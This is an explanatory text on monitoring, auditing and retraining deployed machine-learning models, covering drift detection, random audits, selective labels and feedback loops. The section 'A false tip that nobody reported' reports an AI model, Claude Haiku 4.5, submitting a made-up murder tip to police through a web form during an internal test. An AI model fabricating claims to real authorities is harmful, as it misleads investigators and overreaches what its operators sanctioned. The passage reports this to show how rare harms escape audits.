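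The results warrant caution because the feedback in this experiment was always correct and always arrived, which no help desk can guarantee, and Tablan and colleagues ran each condition only once. Notes can also become outdated, so a memory needs continued feedback for the same reason that weights do. A rule such as "when the ticket is about payroll, send it to finance" would work well until a reorganisation moved payroll to another department, and after that it would make the agent more confidently wrong.

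### When to retrain

Retraining costs money and staff time, and it carries a risk, since a new version can turn out worse than the old one. Not retraining costs whatever the extra errors cost. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put both on one scale. Let c be the cost of retraining once, e the cost of one error, and N the number of cases in each period. Then

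α = c / (eN)

is the cost of retraining, measured against the cost of getting every case in a period wrong. The total to minimise is α times the number of retrainings, plus the sum of the error rates over all the periods.

Suppose retraining the help-desk model costs $3,000, a misrouted ticket costs $5 of someone's time, and 43,000 tickets arrive each month. Then α is 3,000 / (43,000 × 5), or about 0.014, so retraining pays for itself within a month if it lowers the error rate by 1.4 percentage points. If the improvement lasts a year, a reduction of about 0.12 points is enough.

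With steady drift one can go a step further. If the error rate climbs by d each month and each retraining brings it back down, then retraining every τ months costs dτ/2 in extra errors and α/τ in retraining, per month. The sum is smallest when

τ = √(2α/d).

If d is one percentage point, the help desk should retrain about every seven weeks. Because of the square root, a retraining that costs four times as much should happen half as often. Real drift is rarely this steady, so the formula is only a starting point.

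Regol and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile, and sometimes that limit is zero. Let L be the most that one extra period of fresh data can change a model's error rate, and T the number of periods ahead. If T − √(α/L) is less than 1, no retraining is worthwhile. For T = 12 months and L = 0.01, that happens once α passes 1.21, far above the help desk's 0.014.

They also tested the trade-off on real data, including a model that predicts whether electricity prices in New South Wales will rise or fall. With α at 0.9, the best schedule in hindsight was never to retrain, and accuracy averaged 66%. With α at 0.1, the best schedule included 5.6 retrainings on average, and accuracy was 83%. The model and the market were the same in both cases, so a model that is no longer updated hasn't necessarily been neglected.

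The decision to retrain has to be made without hindsight, so Regol and colleagues' method uses the record of a few earlier models to forecast how accurate the current model and its possible replacements will be, then compares the likely costs. At the high price, its total cost was within 1% of the lowest possible. At the low price, it retrained only 2.5 times and its total cost was about 16% above the lowest possible, though still better than the other methods they tried.

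Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, recommends retraining when the probability that the world has shifted exceeds the cost of a needless retraining divided by the cost of staying stale. Suppose a needless retraining costs $1,000 and a stale model costs $500 a day. If a shift would otherwise go uncorrected for ten days, staleness would cost $5,000, so retraining is justified when the chance of a shift exceeds 20%. Rough estimates are enough, and Katz suggests doubling and halving each one to see if the decision changes.

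*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that the harm from an outdated model depends on which cases it receives. A model can be completely out of date about door badges, but if only five of the week's 10,000 tickets mention them, that alone would hardly justify retraining it.

Dasari found that retraining a model on a fixed schedule often works better than waiting for signs of trouble. The comparison allowed each method a fixed number of retrainings, and the model stayed frozen in between. After an abrupt change in the artificial data, accuracy was 70% with scheduled retraining and 62% with retraining whenever errors passed a threshold. After a gradual change, it was 71% and 61%. The threshold method tended to react to random increases in errors early on, and had often used up its retrainings before the real change came. It did slightly better than the schedule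 only when conditions kept switching back and forth, and that difference could have been due to chance.

Retraining needn't be very frequent. In the children's emergency department, monthly retraining was about as good as weekly. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested a loan-default model on the years 2010 to 2018. Its ROC-AUC averaged 0.608 without updates and 0.661 with yearly retraining. One retraining and two recalibrations, which adjust the model's probabilities but not its ranking, gave 0.641 at about 73% lower cost than yearly retraining. Rahman and Tabassum chose that policy after comparing many alternatives on the same years, so a lender choosing in advance would probably do a little worse.

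Most of this evidence comes from replaying old data. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, which surveys earlier reviews, notes that support for automated retraining in medicine rests largely on retrospective and simulated studies, with little from live use. Replays also tend to assume that labels arrive sooner than they would in practice. In Dasari's study, the right answer arrives immediately after each prediction. Rahman and Tabassum retrain each year on loans from the previous three years, which assumes that the outcome of every loan is already known, although a borrower may take years to default. Vela and colleagues list constant access to recent right answers among the basic requirements for retraining. A help desk that no longer records reassignments can still work out what retraining costs, but it has no current error rate to weigh against that cost and no corrected tickets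 to train on if it goes ahead.

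## Why decline goes unnoticed without checked cases

A help desk that no longer records reassignments can still monitor its model without labels. Its engineer can count the tickets, track the words in them, see how many go to each team and log the model's confidence in each choice. These measurements can reveal input drift, but not concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, however much of this data the engineer collects.

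### What inputs and outputs can't show

Let f(x) be the team a frozen model picks for ticket x, and let s(x), between 0 and 1, be its confidence in that choice. A monitor without labels receives x, f(x) and s(x), but not y, the right team. Suppose P(y | x) changes but P(x) does not.

1. The model is frozen, so the ticket x determines f(x) and s(x), and therefore everything the monitor sees.
2. P(x) is the same as before, so any given stream of tickets, choices and confidence scores is exactly as likely as before.
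3. The monitor's alarm depends only on that stream, so it is exactly as likely to go off as before.
4. Accuracy also depends on P(y | x), so it can fall a long way without making an alarm any more likely.

A monitor that gives a false alarm in 5% of normal weeks will therefore still give an alarm in 5% of weeks after the change. This is also true when the model picks its outputs partly at random, as chatbots do, because the odds of each output for a given input stay the same.

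At the help desk, suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 weekly tickets are about invoices, and the model routes 90% of tickets correctly, whether or not they are about invoices. The company then creates a new team to handle invoices. As with the payroll questions, the model keeps sending these tickets to the old team, so it now gets all of them wrong. Accuracy falls to 0.8 × 90% = 72%, and misrouted tickets rise from 1,000 to 2,800 a week. Invoices still make up 20% of tickets, each team receives as many tickets from the model as before, and the model's average confidence is still 90%.

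Real changes usually leave more signs than this example does. Employees whose invoices go unpaid will write again, and tickets containing "third time asking" would eventually show up as input drift. Complaints and appeals would also help, if the company still accepts them. An email to the engineer from whoever decided to create the new team would help more than any amount of monitoring.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested label-free monitoring on 590,000 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then tracked its inputs, scores and uncertainty over five later periods. When he added noise to three of the inputs, the combined signal moved in all five periods. When he instead left the inputs alone and relabelled a growing share of the frauds as legitimate, the signal necessarily moved in none, because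 the relabelling changed nothing that the monitors measured.

The alarms matched the harm poorly. Solozobov measured the model by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its fraud warnings that are right. In the first noisy period, the input monitor gave its worst possible reading, yet the F1 score was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without the noise. In the last relabelled period, the F1 score was 0.008 instead of 0.142, but the monitor gave the same reading as it would have without the relabelling. Part of that drop came from fraud becoming rarer in the relabelled data, which lowers F1 by itself. Even so, an operator relying on this monitor would have investigated the noisy period and missed the relabelled one.

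### Labels that arrive late

Labels often arrive only after the system has made many more decisions. Customers notice fraudulent card charges days or weeks later, and some medical outcomes take years to appear.

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month, expects 5% of borrowers to default, and learns a year later which ones did. (It never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, which is a separate problem.) In January conditions change, and the default rate on new loans jumps to 8%. The lender finds out the following January, after making 12,000 loans that will produce 360 more defaults than it planned for. If it then needs two months to retrain, test and approve a new model, that adds another 60. In general, the number of extra errors is

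N × Δ × (D + R),

where N is the number of decisions a month, Δ is the rise in the error rate, D is the delay before labels arrive and R is the time it takes to respond, both in months. Banks can't do much about D, but R is partly their own choice. Solozobov notes that quality checks at regulated institutions can stretch the time between suspecting a problem and confirming it to six months or more.

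A gradual change is harder to catch than a sudden one. If the default rate rises by half a percentage point a month, the first results to arrive are for loans made before the rise began. They show a default rate of 5%, while the loans the lender is making that day will default at a rate of 11%.

Lenders can look at earlier signs, such as missed payments in the first three months. This shortens the wait, but it assumes that these signs still predict default as they used to. The outcomes that arrive first may also be unrepresentative. Obvious frauds, for example, tend to be discovered sooner than clever ones, so a model that is getting worse at spotting clever ones could seem accurate for months.

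### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Researchers can estimate a model's current accuracy without new labels. The simplest way is to average the model's confidence across cases, and this average equals its accuracy if the model is well calibrated. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which studies classifiers that screen content for safety, proves a version of this result and stresses that the scores must be calibrated to the cases arriving now, but drift erodes that calibration.

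Modern neural networks also tend to be overconfident, which makes the average too optimistic. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method that doesn't need the confidence scores to be right as probabilities. They call it average thresholded confidence, and at the help desk it would work like this:

1. Take 1,000 labelled tickets from around the time of training that the model did not train on, and measure its accuracy. Say it gets 900 right.
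2. Record the model's confidence on each ticket.
3. Find the threshold t that has 10% of the tickets below it, to match the 10% error rate. Say t is 0.62.
4. Run the model on this week's unlabelled tickets. The share with confidence below 0.62 is the estimated error rate.

The 100 tickets below the threshold don't have to be the 100 the model got wrong, because only the totals have to match. If new laptops arrive and 15% of tickets fall below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 85%. After the invoice change, 10% of tickets still fall below 0.62, so the estimate stays at 90% even though the true accuracy is 72%.

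Garg and colleagues tested the method mostly on image classifiers, using altered pictures (blurred ones, for example), separately collected photos and other changes. Its estimates were mostly within one to five percentage points of the true accuracy. On separately collected photos of the kind the model had trained on, estimating accuracy from the model's average confidence was off by 18 points, or 6 after recalibration, while the best version of the new method was off by 2 points, or 0.8 after recalibration. The new method did much worse when a familiar category contained unfamiliar members, such as when a model trained on some dog breeds was tested on others. Its average error in those cases ranged from about 7 to 18 points, although the older methods did even worse.

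They also proved that no method can work for every kind of change. Old labelled cases and new unlabelled ones determine a model's accuracy only if they also determine the new P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, once some assumption is made about how the world has changed. Suppose a help desk used to get 100 tickets a week saying only "my card has stopped working", 60 about credit cards and 40 about door badges, and the model sends them all to the credit card team. This week there are 200. If both problems have become equally more common, 80 of the 200 tickets are in the wrong place. If a badge reader has broken and all the extra tickets are about badges, 140 are. The tickets have the same text in both cases, so a method that relies on the text will give the same estimate for both, and that estimate can't be right for both.

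*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the usual solution is to assume that only the inputs have changed and P(y | x) has stayed the same. This assumption excludes the invoice case, and it isn't always enough to make thresholded confidence reliable. Garg and colleagues give an artificial example in which P(y | x) never changes, but the method still overestimates accuracy because the new cases lie closer to the boundary between the two possible answers.

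Newer methods give better estimates but still need an assumption. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models but still sets its threshold on old labelled cases. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) noticed that models tend to be overconfident about common categories and underconfident about rare ones, so they set a separate threshold for each category, which at the help desk would mean one for each team. Across three image tasks and 197 kinds of change, this cut the average error of thresholded confidence from 4.4 points to 3.5, or to 2.9 when they also recalibrated the model. But when the new images came only from the two rarest categories, category-by-category methods were still off by about 22 points on average. Even an error of three points,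 which may be acceptable for deciding whether a model is usable at a new hospital, is a serious problem when trying to notice a fall from 90% to 85%.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alarm for declines instead of an estimate of accuracy. The method generates many slight variants of a model's final layer, all plausible given the training data, and finds the variant that disagrees with the model most often. If that disagreement is unusually high on new cases, the alarm goes off. With batches of 50 cases, it caught 69% of real declines on heart disease records, 74% on everyday images and 99% on tissue slides. With batches of 20 heart records it caught only 25%, and results varied widely between runs. The alarm mostly did not go off on hospital records that had changed over time without making the model much worse,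 whereas monitors that watch only the inputs tend to raise false alarms in such cases. But it is designed for declines that come with a change in the inputs, so it would miss the invoice change as well.

A compromise is to ask for human labels only when they seem necessary. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that requests labels when the uncertainty of its performance estimate passes a threshold. This is a sensible way to save labels when drift shows up in the inputs. Drift that doesn't show up there won't trigger a request, so some cases have to be checked even when everything looks normal.

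### Random audits

In a random audit, people check cases drawn at random from everything the system handled. The contractor at the help desk does this with closed tickets. The smaller the decline the company wants to catch, the more tickets she needs to check.

Let p₀ be the accuracy the company believes it has and p₁ the lower accuracy it wants to detect. The number of cases required is about

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

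Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall to p₁. With p₀ = 0.90 and p₁ = 0.85, the formula gives (0.588 + 0.300)² / 0.0025, or about 315 cases. The contractor would expect around 32 errors in those cases at 90% accuracy and 47 at 85%, and should raise the alarm at 42 or more.

Checking about 30 tickets would be enough to detect the invoice change, which input monitoring could not reveal. Detecting a fall from 90% to 89% would take about 7,200, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. That number hardly depends on the system's size. A service that handles a million cases a week needs about the same 315 checked cases as the help desk, so large operators can randomly audit a much smaller share of their cases.

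The calculation assumes that the company knows its accuracy used to be 90%. If the company also has to estimate that figure from a sample, it needs nearly 700 cases from each period, which is a good reason to audit a system thoroughly while it is new. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Solozobov describes sequential tests that keep the overall chance low however often someone checks the results, though he didn't use them in his own experiment.

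If the contractor can check 100 tickets a week, she needs just over three weeks to reach 315. During that time, a five-point fall produces about 1,600 extra misrouted tickets.

The sample must be random because checking only suspicious cases can miss the problem. Many companies send low-confidence outputs to staff, which is a good way to fix individual errors. But after the invoice change, the model is still as confident about invoice tickets as before, so most of them would never reach a person. The checker also has to know the current right answer. A contractor working from last year's list of teams would mark the old invoice team as correct and report 90% accuracy, matching the model's confidence.

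### Combining human and model labels

Having a second model check the tickets costs less than human checks, but it can give misleading results. In each application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), an analysis that treated a model's predictions as true labels gave a range that missed the true value. The paper proposes a method that uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of model labels.

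Suppose a second model checks all 10,000 tickets and marks 84% as correctly routed. The contractor checks 300 of them at random. On those 300, the second model marks 85% as correct and she marks 73%, so it is 12 points too generous. The corrected estimate is 84% − 12% = 72%. As a formula,

estimated accuracy = (average model label, all tickets) + (average of human label − model label, checked tickets),

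where a label is 1 for a correctly routed ticket and 0 for a misrouted one. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is right on average even if the second model is biased, because the bias cancels out. The checked tickets still have to be a random sample.

Most of the uncertainty now comes from the differences between the two sets of labels. If the second model nearly always agrees with the contractor, nearly all the differences are zero, and a few hundred checks give a precise estimate of their average. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) weights the model labels so that bad ones count for little. With the best weight and a very large number of model labels, the number of human labels needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the human and model labels. A correlation of 0.7 would cut the contractor's 315 tickets to about 160. At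 a correlation of zero, the number doesn't fall, and the sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reduce to the ordinary ones.

With very few human labels, the method can do worse than ignoring the second model, because the best weight is hard to estimate. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for data following a bell curve, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2) for the method to help, where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.35 with 10 labels but only 0.10 with 100, so it should rarely matter in an audit of a few hundred cases.

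*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a practical example. The researchers used the language model GPT-5.6 Luna to label test sessions as successes or failures, which it did with about 82% accuracy, and obtained true labels for a random tenth of the sessions. They needed about 70% fewer true labels than if they had used true labels for every session, but they needed 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045 to reach the same result. This is usually a good trade for a system already in use, which has plenty of cases and few people to check them.

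A second model reduces the need for human checks least when something has just gone wrong. If a second model applied the help desk's old routing rules perfectly, its labels would have matched the contractor's every time before the invoice change. Afterwards, it would approve 90% of the invoice tickets even though they were all in the wrong place, and the correlation between its labels and the contractor's would drop to about 0.53. The combined estimate would still be right on average, but using the second model would reduce the number of human checks needed by only about 29%. A company that had cut its checks to a handful because the model and the contractor always agreed would be left with a very imprecise estimate.

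### A false tip that nobody reported

Late on 18 July 2026, during an internal test at Anthropic, the company's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The test had the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the tip said that the sender had seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect.

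The false tip went to the police's spam folder and never reached an investigator. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic had received no complaint about the tip for 72 days, but this was not evidence of the output's quality, because no person had read it. The spam filter limited the harm but also removed the most likely source of feedback.

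Anthropic found the tip by reviewing records of its models' actions. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a Japanese news report, says the review began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to tests that used live websites. A random audit would have been a poor way to find a single event like this. If a model does something harmful in one run out of 10,000, people would have to check about 30,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Searching for a particular kind of action, such as submitting a form to a real website, can find it with far less reading, but only if somebody has thought of that kind of action beforehand. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work.

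## When the system's own decisions determine what feedback exists

When a bank refuses a loan, it can't later check whether the applicant would have repaid, because there is no repayment or default to look up. A help desk doesn't have this problem, since an auditor can find out the right team for any ticket, including one the model misrouted.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. Labels are selective when a decision determines which cases get one, so the labelled cases aren't a random sample. A judge learns whether a defendant returns to court only after releasing him, and an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring her. The core difficulty, according to D'Amour (2025) in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is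 supposed to improve.

### Loans the bank never made

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications a year, 2,000 of them from people who have just changed jobs. If the bank lent to all 2,000, 10% would default, but its model predicts 40% because the early records include only five such loans, two of which defaulted. With a true default rate of 10%, two or more of five loans will default about 8% of the time, so a model that sorts applicants into many small groups will probably be badly wrong about a few of those groups.

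The bank earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $5,000 when one defaults, so it lends only if the predicted risk is below about 17%. It therefore refuses all 2,000 people, including the 1,800 who would have repaid, and gives up $800,000 a year in profit. Its records don't show the lost profit. The other 8,000 applicants default about as often as the model predicted, so the model looks accurate.

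Retraining would correct the opposite mistake. If the model predicted a 10% default rate for a group whose true rate was 40%, the bank would lend, lose money, and have the defaults in its next training set. Retraining therefore tends to correct errors that favour applicants but not errors that count against them.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. Let D = 1 mean that the bank accepts an application. The bank needs P(y | x), the chance of default for an applicant with features x, but its records show only P(y | x, D = 1), the chance among people it accepted. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, point out that as labelled cases accumulate, a model's measured error approaches its error on accepted cases, which generally differs from its error on all applicants. Ten more years of lending would add 80,000 loans, none of them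 to people who had just changed jobs. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, note that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate accuracy where it matters most.

So far the bank's error has only persisted, but retraining can also make it grow. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example in which every applicant would repay. Each applicant has a value x, which is −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the rest. The model predicts a repayment chance of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ is its only adjustable number and can't go below zero. The bank accepts anyone with a predicted chance of at least 50%.

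Say θ starts at 1. The model then predicts a 73% chance of repayment for the small group and 27% for the large group, so the bank lends only to the small group. All of these borrowers repay, so retraining raises θ to its upper limit. If that limit is 5, the predictions become 99.3% and 0.7%. Retraining has improved the model's predictions for accepted applicants, but its average loss across all applicants, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, has risen from 1.21 to 4.51.

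The damage comes from extrapolation. One number controls both predictions, so good results for the small group also lower the prediction for the large one. A model that estimated each group separately would have kept its prediction for the large group at 27%, which is still wrong but no worse than before. Real models usually fall between these two cases, with results for one group partly affecting predictions for the other.

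### Learning about refused cases

The most direct remedy is to accept some applicants at random. If the bank lends to 30 of the 2,000, it should see about three defaults if the true rate is 10% and about 12 if the model is right. The test costs about $42,000 if the model is right, but if the model is wrong, lending to the whole group brings in $800,000 a year. Counting only one year's gain, the test is worth running if the model has more than about a 5% chance of being wrong.

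*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) derives the best lending policy when all applicants look alike to the lender. If the lender values money now more than money later, it should start out lenient, become stricter as outcomes come in, and stop lending for good if the repayment rate looks too low. Once lending stops, no new outcomes arrive to correct the estimate, so early bad luck can permanently exclude a creditworthy group even under the optimal policy. A lender that cares only about its average return over an unlimited future should always accept some applicants.

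Random acceptance can also harm people. A borrower who defaults ends up with a damaged credit record, and few people would want a judge to release murder suspects at random to improve a dataset.

Weighting makes better use of the outcomes that exist. If the bank accepted 5% of a group at random, it can count each of those loans 20 times. This works only if every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance, and if the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the first of these conditions often fails. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, which would leave no outcomes to weight.

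One proposed method fills in missing outcomes using experts' decisions, wherever experts nearly always decide the same way. It was tested on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. If staff had less than a 5% chance of investigating a call, the method filled in the missing outcome as if the child had not later been placed outside the home. This barely changed overall accuracy, because staff were seldom that certain. The method helped a great deal in an altered dataset where the experts' confident decisions were correct by design, but the ordinary model's weakness showed up only when the test included the filled-in cases. The method can also reproduce mistakes that experts share. If every loan officer has always refused people with new jobs, it would record those applicants as people who would have defaulted, even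 if they would have repaid.

When several people make the decisions, differences in how strict they are make it possible to compare a model's decisions with theirs. Suppose a bank assigns applications to its officers at random, and a strict officer approves 600 out of 1,000 while a lenient one approves 900 out of 1,000. The bank knows the outcomes of all 900 of the lenient officer's loans, so it can remove the 300 that the model rates as riskiest and count the defaults among the rest. If the remaining 600 include 36 defaults and the strict officer's 600 include 48, the model has done better than the strict officer at the same approval rate. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls this method contraction.

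Chen and colleagues use the same kind of disagreement to train models. They show that it can reveal the default rate among all applicants, but only if the gap in leniency is unrelated to any risk that the officers noticed but the data omit. They consider this assumption too strong, and it seems unlikely to hold, since officers presumably disagree most about doubtful cases. Neither method helps with applicants whom every officer refuses. A bank that replaces its officers with one model and one cutoff no longer has strict and lenient decisions to compare.

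The bank can also settle for a range of possible default rates, an approach called partial identification. If the 8,000 people it accepted default at a rate of 5%, the rate for all 10,000 applicants must lie between 4%, if none of the refused would default, and 24%, if all of them would. An added assumption can narrow the range. Suppose the most similar accepted applicants default at 8%, and the bank is sure that the rate for people with new jobs is within 15 percentage points of that. The rate for people with new jobs is then between 0% and 23%. This rules out the model's 40%, though it doesn't prove that lending to them is profitable.

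Valdrighi and colleagues retrain models against the worst case within such a range. In a simulated lending market, the average range for refused applicants shrank to about eight percentage points, and the models did almost as well as one trained on all applicants' outcomes. But the simulation supplied the true limit on how much similar applicants can differ. A real bank can't learn that limit from accepted applicants alone, though it could estimate it by accepting a small number of applicants at random. Without knowing such a limit, Liu and colleagues can sometimes identify an algorithm that is more accurate than the current one for both of two groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This result applies when accuracy means the share of correct decisions.

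### Assistants that stay silent

Like the bank, an assistant that chooses when to offer help gets feedback on only some of its decisions. Its records include the suggestions users rejected, but not the times it should have offered help and didn't.

Suppose a coding assistant has 1,000 opportunities a day to make a suggestion. It makes 200 suggestions, and the programmer accepts 120 of them, or 60%. A suggestion would also have been welcome on 80 of the 800 occasions when it made none. Its developers then retrain it for a higher acceptance rate, and it makes only 100 suggestions a day, of which the programmer accepts 75. The measured acceptance rate rose to 75%, but useful suggestions fell from 120 to 75 and missed opportunities rose from 80 to 125. *Proactive Service Agents* warns that using acceptances as the reward favours moments when a suggestion is easy to accept and may neglect people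 the assistant could have helped.

The published figures for Cursor Tab, 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate, look better than this. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about 1% more suggestions in total, so the update seems to have removed mostly unwanted ones. The figures don't measure how often the tool made no suggestion when a programmer would have liked one.

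Developers can estimate missed chances by having the assistant speak at random in, say, 2% of the cases where it would normally stay silent. In the original example, that means 16 extra suggestions, each representing 50 silent moments. If users accepted two, the estimate would be 100 missed chances, not far from the true 80. But one more or one fewer acceptance would change the estimate by 50, so a useful estimate takes many days of data. Developers also need to log how likely the assistant was to speak each time. An unwanted code suggestion takes a second of the user's attention, but random action is much harder to justify for an assistant that can spend money or send messages. *Proactive Service Agents* would allow exploration only when ethical and safety conditions permit it.

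A coding tool can generate a suggestion without displaying it and compare it with what the programmer types next. This identifies cases where the suggestion would have saved typing, but not cases where it would have been better than what the programmer thought of.

### Patrols and recorded crime

Police forces use software such as PredPol to decide where to send patrols, based on past crime records. Patrols then find crimes in the places they visit, and those crimes enter the records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this loop as an urn full of balls:

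1. Each recorded crime is a ball marked with its district, A or B.
2. Every day an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and visits that district.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball for that district goes into the urn.

Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime, but the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B because police used to patrol A more. Patrols should be split equally, but A's long-run share is random and centred on 60%, with about a 95% chance of falling between 50% and 70%. Further patrols don't reveal that the districts are alike.

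Now suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, and each district starts with 100 balls. On average, the first 1,000 visits add 50 balls for A and 55 for B, which gives B 50.8% of the next 1,000 visits. B's share is then 51.4%, and after 5,000 visits it is 52.7%, already above the 52.4% that would be proportional to crime. The share keeps rising, and Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the visits.

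This can take a very long time. With rates this close, B's share would reach only about 61% after roughly 240,000 visits. The loop runs faster if the software discards old records, because each new crime then has more effect on the split. One simulation, based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, discarded 1% of the records each round. When it split patrols between the two districts with the most recorded crime, the top district should have received 56.7% of them, but within 1,000 days it was getting practically all of them.

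Crimes that residents report are a partial remedy, because they enter the records regardless of where patrols go. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the urn formula gives B a long-run share of 53.6% instead of 100%, and gives the busier of the two Oakland districts about 60%. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that these shares are still wrong. But they are far closer to the truth than a complete runaway, which suggests that even a modest amount of independent feedback can help a lot. The calculation assumes that residents report crime at the true rate and that patrols don't affect how much they report. In simulations of PredPol itself, even a large number of reports did not reliably prevent the runaway.

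A better correction is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the software keeps only 10% of the crimes that officers find there, and 90% of those they find in B. The extra visits and the deletions cancel out, so the records grow in proportion to actual crime. In the simulations, both the urn and PredPol then settled around the correct split, though PredPol's results remained noisy. Like weighting in the loan example, this requires some patrols in every district, because a force that always goes to the top-ranked district finds no crimes anywhere else. The correction also fails if officers overlook more crime in one district than in another.

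### Predictions that change the outcome

Patrols mostly affect which crimes end up in the records, but a prediction can also change the event it predicts. If a bank rates a borrower as risky, it charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using model θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

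PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), for cases z from D(θ).

Retraining takes data from D(θ), the distribution produced by the current model θ, and picks the model with the lowest loss on that data. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

Repeated retraining settles on one stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that there is no such guarantee if the loss lacks this curvature or smoothness, or if the data respond too strongly.

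Suppose, for example, that the bank predicts the same default rate θ for all borrowers, and the actual rate is 6% + εθ because the bank charges more interest when it predicts more defaults. Each retraining sets θ to the rate just observed. With ε = 0.5, a prediction of 6% leads to 9% defaults, then 10.5%, then 11.25%, approaching 12%. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition for convergence is ε < 1. With ε = 1.2, the predictions rise from 6% to 13.2% to 21.8% and keep rising until everyone defaults.

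The stable model isn't necessarily good. It predicts a 12% chance of default and 12% of borrowers default, so it looks perfectly calibrated, and further retraining won't change it. Yet half of those defaults happen only because of the prediction. The model's average squared error is about 0.106, whereas a model that predicted no defaults would score 0.06, because only 6% of borrowers would then default. Retraining would replace that better model, because a prediction of 6% fits the resulting data more closely.

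Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the one with the lowest performative risk must be close together if the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is sharply curved. In this example, the stable prediction is 12% and the lowest-risk one is 0%, but their limit only guarantees that the two are at most 100 percentage points apart, which is true of any two predictions. The lowest-risk model is also not always best for the people concerned. In another of their examples, a coin's bias shifts towards the prediction, and the lowest-risk model exaggerates its predictions because that makes the coin easier to predict.

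*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there may be no stable model if the response is abrupt. Cutoffs cause abrupt responses because a tiny change in a score can turn a refusal into a loan. Hospitals also use cutoffs to decide when a model should warn a doctor.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In a hypothetical hospital, a model warns doctors when a patient's risk of deteriorating exceeds 20%. Of every 1,000 patients, 200 have an abnormal blood test. Without early treatment, half of those 200 deteriorate, as do 5% of the other 800. The model flags the 200 and doctors treat them early, which prevents four out of five deteriorations. As a result, 20 of the 200 get worse instead of 100.

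An engineer then retrains the model on the new records, in which only 10% of patients with an abnormal test deteriorated. That is below the cutoff, so the new version gives no warnings. Doctors who rely on it stop treating these patients early, and 100 of the next 200 deteriorate. The next retraining brings the warnings back. Deteriorations alternate between 60 and 140 per 1,000 patients, but they would have stayed at 60 if the hospital had kept the original model.

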